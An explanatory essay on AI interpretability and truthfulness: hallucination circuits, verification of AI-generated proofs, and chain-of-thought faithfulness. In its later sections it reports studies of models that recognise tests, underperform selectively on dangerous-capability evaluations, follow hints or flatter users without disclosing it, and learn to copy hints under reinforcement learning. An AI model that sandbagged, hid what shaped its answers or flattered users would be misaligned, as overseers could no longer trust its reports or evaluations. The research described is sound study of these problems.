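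In ten tokens of text, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold between those values can separate flat lists from nested ones. Two opening brackets in forty tokens give only 0.05, below the short flat list's 0.1, so the model should fail on long nested lists, and it did. Gao and colleagues also predicted that a stray opening bracket in a comment would raise the average, and adding one made the model put two closing brackets on a flat list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

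Chatbots also invent facts, and some of these seem to result from a fault similar to the one behind the misplaced bracket. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained a substitute for its feed-forward parts, built from 30 million *features*, which are units that are each active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, they mapped how the features influenced one another, then tested the map by changing the corresponding activations in the original model. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active as an intermediate step towards the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

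With this method they found a circuit that affects whether Claude answers a factual question or declines. It works roughly like this:

1. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default.
2. If the question names a person or thing that is familiar from training, "known entity" features become active.
3. The known-entity features suppress the features for declining.
4. The model then gives an answer instead of saying that it doesn't know.

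When a name is unfamiliar, the model declines to answer by default. The mechanism fails when a familiar name suppresses this refusal even though the model lacks the requested fact. Suppose a user asks for the title of a minor novelist's third book. The novelist's name may be common enough in the training data to seem familiar, even though the model never learned that title. The model then doesn't decline, and produces a title that sounds right. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that faulty suppression of the refusal often causes such inventions. Familiarity with a name usually correlates with knowing facts about the person, much as the average number of brackets usually correlates with depth, and both mechanisms fail in cases where the correlation doesn't hold.

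Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, has similar signals. Steering them can make the model decline questions about familiar entities or invent attributes for unfamiliar ones, so the signals affect its answers.

It is uncertain how much of the behaviour this explains. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their maps for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from the successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The substitute also leaves the attention parts unexplained. These limits apply to the method as a whole and do not show what share of Claude's invented answers comes from this circuit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, says that the company does not understand how models do most of the things they do. Claude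 3.5 Haiku is still opaque, but the circuit explains some falsehoods and gives a good guess about where to find more, such as in answers to questions about people who are slightly famous.

### A falsehood in plain view

Readers can spot a falsehood without special tools when a model's own chain of thought contradicts it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, has a section on a behaviour it calls "answer thrashing". *Answer Thrashing*, a page of notes on the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes two examples. In one, the model repeatedly wrote "81.0 mW" although its chain of thought put the answer at 405 or 810 mW and included complaints that it kept writing the wrong number. In the other, it kept writing "UseFieldNameByDefault" in a piece of code where the intended name was "UseDefaultIfEmpty".

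A reader of such a transcript can see that the number is wrong by the model's own account, but not why it keeps appearing. It has the digits of 810 with the decimal point one place too far to the left. That may be a clue or a coincidence, and only investigating the model's activations could show which. Text that anyone can read can therefore expose a falsehood without making the system transparent.

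If the reasoning is good evidence of what the model believes, "81.0 mW" is dishonest in the strict sense as well as false. Yet nothing in the example suggests an attempt to mislead. According to the same notes, the model usually recovers and completes its task, and occasionally it gives up and returns an empty answer, which contains no falsehood. The behaviour appears in an estimated one in 10,000 transcripts, about 70 per cent less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly one in 3,000 for the earlier model. Thrashing is therefore a minor source of false final answers, though it is a clear case of a model giving an answer that it rejected in its reasoning.

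Contradictions of this kind seem to be unusual. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judges that the model's written reasoning is a good reflection of what it goes on to do. Anthropic also notes that the model tends to reason about how somebody will grade its output, with apparently modest effects on behaviour, and considers this worth watching. A model that works out what a grader wants to read has a reason to state that instead of its own conclusion. An overseer could catch this in the chain of thought, but only if she reads it and it is faithful.

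### A readable model too simple for its task

A model can also be fully readable and still be wrong because it omits something that matters. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) built a model to estimate apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting amount. This formula accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in prices. But it leaves out the number of bedrooms, so it values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than one of the same size with a single bathroom.

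Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for structured data, such as tables with columns for age or income. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on data whose columns have a natural meaning. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance on a fixed dataset by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed false assumptions and errors in the data, and then reprocessing the data.

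Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that requires more than 130 inputs. She compares it with a list of three rules that an algorithm learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions.

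The comparison with COMPAS does not show that a short list can match a complex learned model. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. It is a black box because it is secret. Her better evidence is that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predict reoffending about equally well, across many definitions of reoffending. Equal accuracy also means that the readable list makes about as many mistakes as the model it matches, but it has the advantage that a judge can see which factors it leaves out.

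Rudin's own formula shows how a preference for short models can add errors. Her algorithms look for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

For a rule list, the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1 per cent of the cases to be worth including. A rule that would correct nine cases in 1,000 is left out, and those nine predictions stay wrong. The designer can lower $\lambda$ to allow a longer list, so how much accuracy she gives up depends on the data and on how long a list her readers can tolerate.

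Language is a harder case because text does not come as a table of meaningful columns. Gao and colleagues made language models more readable by training sparse ones, whose circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A developer who chooses this kind of readability therefore gets a much weaker model for the same amount of computing power. A weaker model probably states more falsehoods, although the experiments measured how well the models predicted Python code, not whether they stated truths.

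These results do not contradict Rudin, whose claim is mainly about structured data. They also concern a weaker kind of readability. Anyone can remember three rules, but each circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand took about a day of a researcher's work, even though they chose tasks that looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models are individually interpretable, which is not true of ordinary models. This strengthens the case that sparse models are readable, but it does not make large ones practical.

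### Do people notice the mistakes they can see?

A readable model might still protect its users from falsehoods if they could spot and correct its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments using apartment prices, with a total of 3,800 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment, and that either showed the amount it added for each feature or was a black box. The fifth group had no model. After ten practice apartments, each participant with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve more, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Showing the model's workings did not change its predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come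 from the presentation.

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense it was more transparent to them. Yet on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs, even though following the two-feature model would have improved their estimates.

The last two apartments were included to test whether participants would notice a large mistake. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Participants who saw the model's workings stayed closer to its price than those who did not ($p = 0.003$), so their final estimates were worse. For the other, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the workings made no significant difference to how far participants departed from the model's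 price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, had similar results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed numbers distracted people from the odd layout. People may also have stuck close to their own guess of what the model would predict, and those who could see its workings guessed more accurately, and so higher. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before seeing the model, and the disadvantage of seeing its workings disappeared. In the fourth, 800 people used the model without first guessing its prediction. The disadvantage returned, so sticking to that guess cannot be the whole explanation. But when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the model more, and seeing the workings no longer made a significant difference.

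Seeing the model's workings did not help people correct its large mistakes in any of the four experiments, and in three of them it got in the way unless a warning drew attention to the problem. The participants were laypeople using one simple kind of model, so the result may not hold for doctors or engineers. The researchers could see from the same model's workings that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. But they were looking for mistakes, while the participants were trying to price an apartment.

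## How can an opaque system be truthful, and how would anyone know?

Evans and colleagues imagine System T, a truthful but opaque network trained to imitate truthful people. This training makes the network's answers resemble those people's answers but doesn't determine how the network produces them, so it may state truths by a method that no person uses and nobody can interpret.

Imitation alone doesn't ensure truthfulness, though. If the people it imitates share a mistake, the network will copy it. The network may also copy their statements without having the evidence they had. A doctor can truthfully write "lungs clear" after listening to a patient's chest, but a network trained on thousands of her notes may write the same about a patient nobody has examined. So the developer has some reason to hope that the network is truthful, but has to check its statements to find out.

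### What a clean record shows

Suppose an assessor picks $n$ of the users' questions at random, checks the system's answer to each, and finds no errors. Let $p$ be the share of all its answers that are wrong. The chance that $n$ random checks turn up no error is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. To find the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, she sets this chance to 5 per cent and solves for $p$:

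$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. So if $n$ random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.1 per cent. A system that erred more often than that would pass all 3,000 checks less than 5 per cent of the time.

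The assessor doesn't need to know anything about the mechanism, but she needs many checks. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could stay within the 0.1 per cent limit and still give almost 1,000 wrong answers daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million checks that find no errors. She also has to be able to recognise errors. If she catches only half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

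The rule also works only if later questions resemble the ones she checked. Suppose a system gets every question about a new tax wrong, and one question in 5,000 concerns that tax. An assessor who makes 3,000 random checks has a 55 per cent chance of seeing none of these questions. Once the tax takes effect and one question in twenty is about it, the system will be wrong at least 5 per cent of the time, fifty times the limit she calculated.

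A good record on one task also does not guarantee good results on similar tasks. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks. On one complex managerial task, however, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who worked without it.

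### Checking the answer instead of the system

In some fields, people can check each answer directly, whatever system produced it, as they can with System C's printed divisions. Mathematicians can do this for much harder claims with a *proof assistant*, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, an author, human or AI, writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a language in which every statement has exactly one meaning. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules.

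The kernel checks every proof the same way, regardless of where it came from. People still have to trust the kernel, but it is short enough for experts to read. People also have to check that the author did not add convenient axioms or use Lean's "sorry" keyword, which lets the author skip a step by marking it as unproved.

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalisation. For the rest, readers have only the written arguments, some of which OpenAI warned could contain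 errors.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the other two. It also revised fourteen others. Reports differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, whereas Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

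The three withdrawals out of 722, about 0.4 per cent, reflect only the fatal mistakes found within a day, so they do not give the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Having experts check every line of a random sample of the unformalised results would give a much better idea of how many are wrong.

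Review by other AI models can't replace checking by the kernel. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript in which GPT-6 Pro had repaired a faulty proof and three AI reviews had then found nothing wrong. OSVerify, a more specialised checking tool, later found another error that broke the proof. It also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. The company's internal review had missed these mistakes, which experts confirmed, though the main conclusions still held after revision.

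### What Lean does not certify

The kernel certifies a formal theorem, but somebody still has to check that the theorem matches the paper's claim. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A theorem about "every natural number $n$ with $n - 5 = 0$" therefore covers all six numbers from 0 to 5 in Lean, instead of only 5 as in ordinary arithmetic.

A formal proof can differ from the written proof it is meant to translate, even when the theorem is the same. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x = 0$ it equals −1, while the original equals 1. They asked the model to write this proof in Lean, and it returned a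 valid proof that used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted the new proof, but the written one was still wrong.

They also found mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and released both a paper and a Lean formalisation. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code needs five, so the code proves a weaker statement. At another, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper's proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

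If Hansen is right, Lean has certified the theorem but not the paper. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, as long as experts have read the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. But an assessor judging whether the model is truthful in everything it writes also has to judge each lemma in the paper, and she can't assume Lean has checked it.

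Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can reliably translate mathematical prose into Lean while keeping its meaning, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. A mathematician can still check a single theorem, since the result concerns all possible texts, but she may struggle to understand the paper. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Developers can try to train models to write more readable solutions, but a theorem with a valid formal proof is true even if the prose is bad.

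### Can reliability justify belief without understanding?

Philosophers argued about unreadable proofs long before language models existed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They used a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this result changed the meaning of "proof". Mathematicians can check a traditional proof step by step, but nobody had checked the computer's part this way, so belief in the theorem depended partly on empirical evidence that computers are reliable.

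Tymoczko compared this with an imaginary community of Martian mathematicians who accept some results only because a genius called Simon says he has verified them. Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people recognise a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs also rest on empirical beliefs, for example that whoever did a long calculation did it correctly. Both replies seem right, but people still need a reason to trust the calculation. Georges Gonthier gave them a better one in 2005, when he completed a version of the four-colour proof that a proof assistant could check from beginning to end. When a language model states a theorem without a formal proof, the only reason to trust it is its record, as with Simon.

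Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend reliance on such records in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which concerns computer simulations too complex for any person to follow in full. They call their view *computational reliabilism*. It adapts an older theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On their view, a scientist can be justified in believing a simulation's result without being able to trace it, provided she has good grounds for thinking the simulation reliable. They list four sources of such grounds:

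- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results fit the world
- checks of whether the results survive changes to the model's assumptions
- the history of successes and failures with similar methods
- the judgement of experts

Language models fit this account less well than simulations do. A climate simulation starts from equations that physicists have independent reasons to believe, so they can check whether the program solves those equations correctly. A language model has no such equations about tax law or medicine. The argument for relying on it therefore depends more on its track record, which brings back an old objection to reliabilism, that any answer can be classed under many processes, some more reliable than others. A model might be right 99.9 per cent of the time on medical questions and 60 per cent of the time on interactions between rare drugs.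 A pharmacist asking about one of those interactions needs the second figure, and the first would mislead her.

Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that in medicine, careful tests of accuracy for a specific use should count for more than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have often been confident in theories about mechanisms that turned out to be wrong. An often-cited case shows how specific the use has to be. Models trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because doctors had treated those patients more intensively. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Researchers noticed the problem because one of the models was readable. London could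 fairly answer that accuracy on old records was the wrong test and that a trial of the actual decision would have exposed the error, but patients might have been harmed before it did.

Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied computational reliabilism to medical AI. They concluded in 2021 that reliability can justify believing an opaque system's result, but does not by itself justify a doctor in acting on it. The doctor also has to consider what the patient values and who is responsible for a mistake.

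### The open-box fallacy and the surgeon

Konrad and colleagues apply this argument to the decision to deploy a system. They accept what they call the open-box principle, that evidence about a system's mechanism can make deployment safer. The *open-box fallacy* is to treat such evidence as the decisive condition for deployment. They argue that the evidence is unnecessary when people can check the outputs independently. They also argue that it is insufficient, because people can understand a system perfectly and still use it for the wrong task, or give those it harms no way to appeal.

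Their alternative is to authorise a particular use of a system, never the model in general. Each use must have six things: a defined scope, an independent way to check outputs, monitoring after release, somebody accountable, a route for affected people to contest decisions, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. If $v_i$ is 1 when use $d$ has the $i$th of these and 0 when it doesn't, the overall result is

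$$\text{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d)$$

A single zero therefore blocks the use, however strong the other five are.

They point to surgeons to show that this is normal practice. A hospital relies on a surgeon's exams and supervised practice, monitoring of her results, malpractice law, and the power to take away her licence. It does not need a theory of how she thinks before it lets her operate. This does show that people can reasonably trust an expert whose thinking nobody can inspect.

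It is weaker evidence that the same kind of testing would be enough for an AI system. Examiners can infer a lot from a few exams because they know what people are like. A surgeon who can repair a heart valve can almost certainly count the sponges afterwards. But Konrad and colleagues themselves cite a study in which language models recognised letters but could not reliably count them. Surgeons also explain their decisions to colleagues who share their training, and the threat of losing a licence gives them a reason to be careful when nobody is watching. With an AI system, that threat works only through the people who build or deploy it. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents an earlier group of results, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of proofs whose arguments its model had generated.

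In other ways an AI system is easier to license. An assessor can test a model on 3,000 cases before it is used on patients, and the results apply to every copy with the same weights and settings. But the copies also share every flaw, so a model's blind spot endangers patients in every hospital that uses it, not just those of a single surgeon. A developer can also replace the model overnight, and the record then applies to a system that is no longer in use.

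The six conditions also go well beyond current practice. Konrad and colleagues rate five existing areas of regulation, from medicine to criminal justice, and none is strong on all six. They cite a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 62 had documents containing a prospective study for monitoring after release. Applied strictly, their rule would probably have kept most of the others off the market. That may be a good policy, but societies have not usually treated opaque expertise that way.

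### Where outside checks fail

All these methods need someone who can tell whether an answer is right. Evans and colleagues imagine a hunter-gatherer trying to evaluate the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs, and expect people to be in a similar position with very capable AI. One remedy they suggest is to have other AI systems help the evaluators, which works only if those systems are truthful enough. Konrad and colleagues would not let a system act on its own in a field where its outputs can't be checked, but would still let it advise a named person. This gives the public someone to hold responsible, but gives that person no more reason to believe the system's answer.

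Secrecy can have the same effect even when a claim could in principle be checked. In October 2026, OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous open problem by proving the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the proof is released, outside mathematicians can judge the claim only by OpenAI's record.

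Changed conditions cause a different failure. The answers may be easy to check, but earlier checks no longer apply. The new tax was one example, and an update to the model can have the same effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Monitoring can catch such changes, but only after the system has given some bad answers. To rule out bad answers in advance, people would need a way to reason about inputs that nobody has tried, and understanding the mechanism might provide one.

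Finally, a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), whom Konrad and colleagues cite, had models sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed that prompting or training can make language models underperform selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities. Together these results undermine the rule of three, though neither shows that a model has hidden falsehoods from an assessor of its own accord. Suppose a system recognises nine checks in ten and is always truthful on those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean checks show how it behaves when it takes a question to be real. The limit on its error rate in those conditions rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the assessor cannot know this.

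Proof assistants avoid this problem because a formal proof is valid or invalid whether or not the model predicted that anyone would check it. For other answers, the assessor can sample real conversations after they have taken place, when the system can no longer change its behaviour. This works well for common falsehoods, but if a system states a particular falsehood in only one conversation in a million, 3,000 random checks have a 99.7 per cent chance of missing it. Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a system is plausibly the most direct way to detect a hidden aim to deceive, and that such evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal.

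## Does an explanation show how the answer was really reached?

When nobody can check an answer directly, people often judge it by its source. A dose that a model looked up in a medical database deserves more trust than the same dose if the model guessed it. Evans and colleagues expect process explanations to make truthful systems easier to develop and certify, because knowing where a belief came from helps people evaluate it. This works only if the explanation is faithful, and even a faithful explanation can accompany a false answer.

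Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and adds a guess. In each case below, the model takes its answer from her guess.

| User's guess | Reason the model gives | Is the explanation faithful? | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | It followed her guess | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | It followed her guess | Yes | No |
| Canberra | Parliament sits there | No | Yes |
| Sydney | It is the largest city | No | No |

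In the third case, which is the hardest to notice, the answer is true and the reason is good, but the next user who guesses Sydney will be told Sydney. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes an experiment that collected real cases of this kind. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a remark in which the user tentatively suggested the correct answer. They kept the cases where the model now answered correctly and its chain of thought didn't mention the remark. Only three cases were rejected for mentioning it. A few of the remaining correct answers may have been lucky second attempts, but in the rest the remark corrected the answer and the reasoning left it out.

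People can get a process explanation from an external tool, from the model's chain of thought, or by asking the model how it reached its answer.

### Tools that highlight the input

The most familiar external tools score each part of the input by how much it mattered. For an image, the result is a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that supposedly drove the decision. For a text, it is a set of highlighted words. As Sun explains, some tools delete or mask a word and measure how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the input. LIME fits a simple, readable model to the complex model's behaviour on variations of a single input.

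Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They drew a map for a picture using a trained image classifier, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working backwards, and redrew the map at each stage. A network with random weights can't recognise what is in the picture, so a map that explains how the trained network recognised it should change. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

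Plain gradient maps and those from a method called Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, so they would have shown a neat bird whatever the network was doing. They looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training, produces similar outlines.

A method that passes these tests responds to the model's weights, but it may still give a poor account of them. Suppose a model reads "Ana lives in California, USA" and accepts the claim "Ana lives in the United States". The model relied on both "California" and "USA", but a tool that deletes one word at a time would give each a score of zero, because either word is enough for the model to accept the claim.

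*Shapley values*, which the popular tool SHAP estimates, deal with this by averaging each word's contribution over every order in which the words could be added. Here, whichever of the two words comes first contributes everything and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5. But an exact calculation has to consider every subset of the words, and a text of 20 words has more than a million. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Towards Transparent AI* that it is unclear what should replace a removed word. They also note that LIME's scores may not add up to the model's actual output, and that it can give a score to a feature that is absent. Even a correct score shows only that a word mattered, not what the model did with it.

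A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do when something changes. If a model picks a television show because it was a big hit, making the show obscure should make the model less likely to pick it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this counterfactual test to explanations of language models. In one experiment on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, predictions based on the transcript alone scored 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding interpretability tools did not improve the predictions, though the information from the tools may still have been faithful.

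### The hint experiment

A chain of thought seems more promising because the model writes it before answering and can use what it has written. Many researchers take it for an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable. The proportion was higher in medical AI, at 16 of 42.

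To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers plant an influence that they can recognise. They ask a model 100 multiple-choice questions, then ask the same questions again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. Suppose 40 answers change to the option in the hint. The hint probably caused these changes, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. If the hint appears in only 10 of the 40, the disclosure rate is

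$$\frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{answers that changed to the hinted option}} = \frac{10}{40} = 25\%$$

The disclosure rate leaves out the other 60 questions because nobody can tell whether the hint affected those answers. It also doesn't measure how often the model follows a hint without disclosing it, which happened here in 30 of the 100 answers. A model that changed only 4 answers and disclosed the hint once would have the same disclosure rate, but only 3 such answers.

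Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions and gave other reasons for choosing it, without mentioning the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so length isn't a sign that a chain of thought is faithful.

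Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Disclosure ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not clearly better. The kind of hint also made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Disclosure rate |
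|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models' explanations were most likely to mention a hint when it involved breaking rules and least likely when it involved social pressure. This helps an overseer looking for cheating more than one worried about flattery.

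These percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's experiment, nearly twice its score in Chen's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judges used different criteria. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compares three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found disclosure in 74.4 per cent. Keywords combined with a panel of AI judges gave 82.6 per cent. A single AI judge, told to count a hint only if the reasoning depended on it, gave 69.7 per cent. The scoring method can also change the ranking of models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B comes first under the panel method and seventh under the single judge.

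Users may also see less than researchers do. In a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. "Suppression", Young's term for this, seems too strong, because the prompt asked for exactly one of four options and a short reply to such a question doesn't normally list everything that influenced it. Still, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the disclosures.

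### Influences in ordinary use

In real use, the influence on an answer often comes from a document or search result rather than the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this with 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model learns the user's politics from her message or from a tool that retrieves her files. Either source may give a plain summary of her politics or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model has to infer them. The researchers then checked whether answers that matched her preference came with a recorded decision to tailor them.

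All 15 models recorded this decision less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the preference came through the tool than when the same words appeared in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

Some of this gap may have causes other than unfaithfulness. Each question had two sides, and answers matched the user's preference in only 43 to 58 per cent of cases across the conditions. Some must have matched by coincidence, and in those cases the model had no tailoring to disclose. Disclosure would also fall if models ignored retrieved files more often. Even so, an overseer reading the reasoning would find fewer records of tailoring based on retrieved content, which supplies much of the information used by agents that search files and email.

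Researchers can also find unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose work *Would this change your answer?* summarises, looked for contradictions between answers to paired questions. A model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", and give an argument for each. At least one answer must be false, and a general bias towards "yes" would explain the pair better than either argument does. Such contradictions made up a small share of responses, but they can still matter when a model answers millions of questions.

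Ordinary training can make the problem worse. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems by *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards good results. The arithmetic problems came with hints, 75 per cent of which were correct, so a model could score about 75 per cent by copying the hints without learning any arithmetic. As training continued, the model followed wrong hints more often, but its chains of thought rarely mentioned them. The reward depended on the answer, so nothing encouraged the model to describe its shortcut. With modified training methods, the model disclosed its use of hints more often and copied wrong hints less often, though the setting was simple and the hints were easy to identify.

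Even if a model's written reasoning doesn't show how it reached its answer, a doctor or other user may still be able to use it as a rationalising explanation, that is, as an argument for the answer. Zohny's *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* (2025) discusses AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google that writes out its reasoning and cites clinical guidelines. Zohny acknowledges that the reasoning may be a justification constructed afterwards, and suggests that the citations may deserve more weight. A clinician can check whether the cited guideline supports the treatment, however the model arrived at its recommendation.

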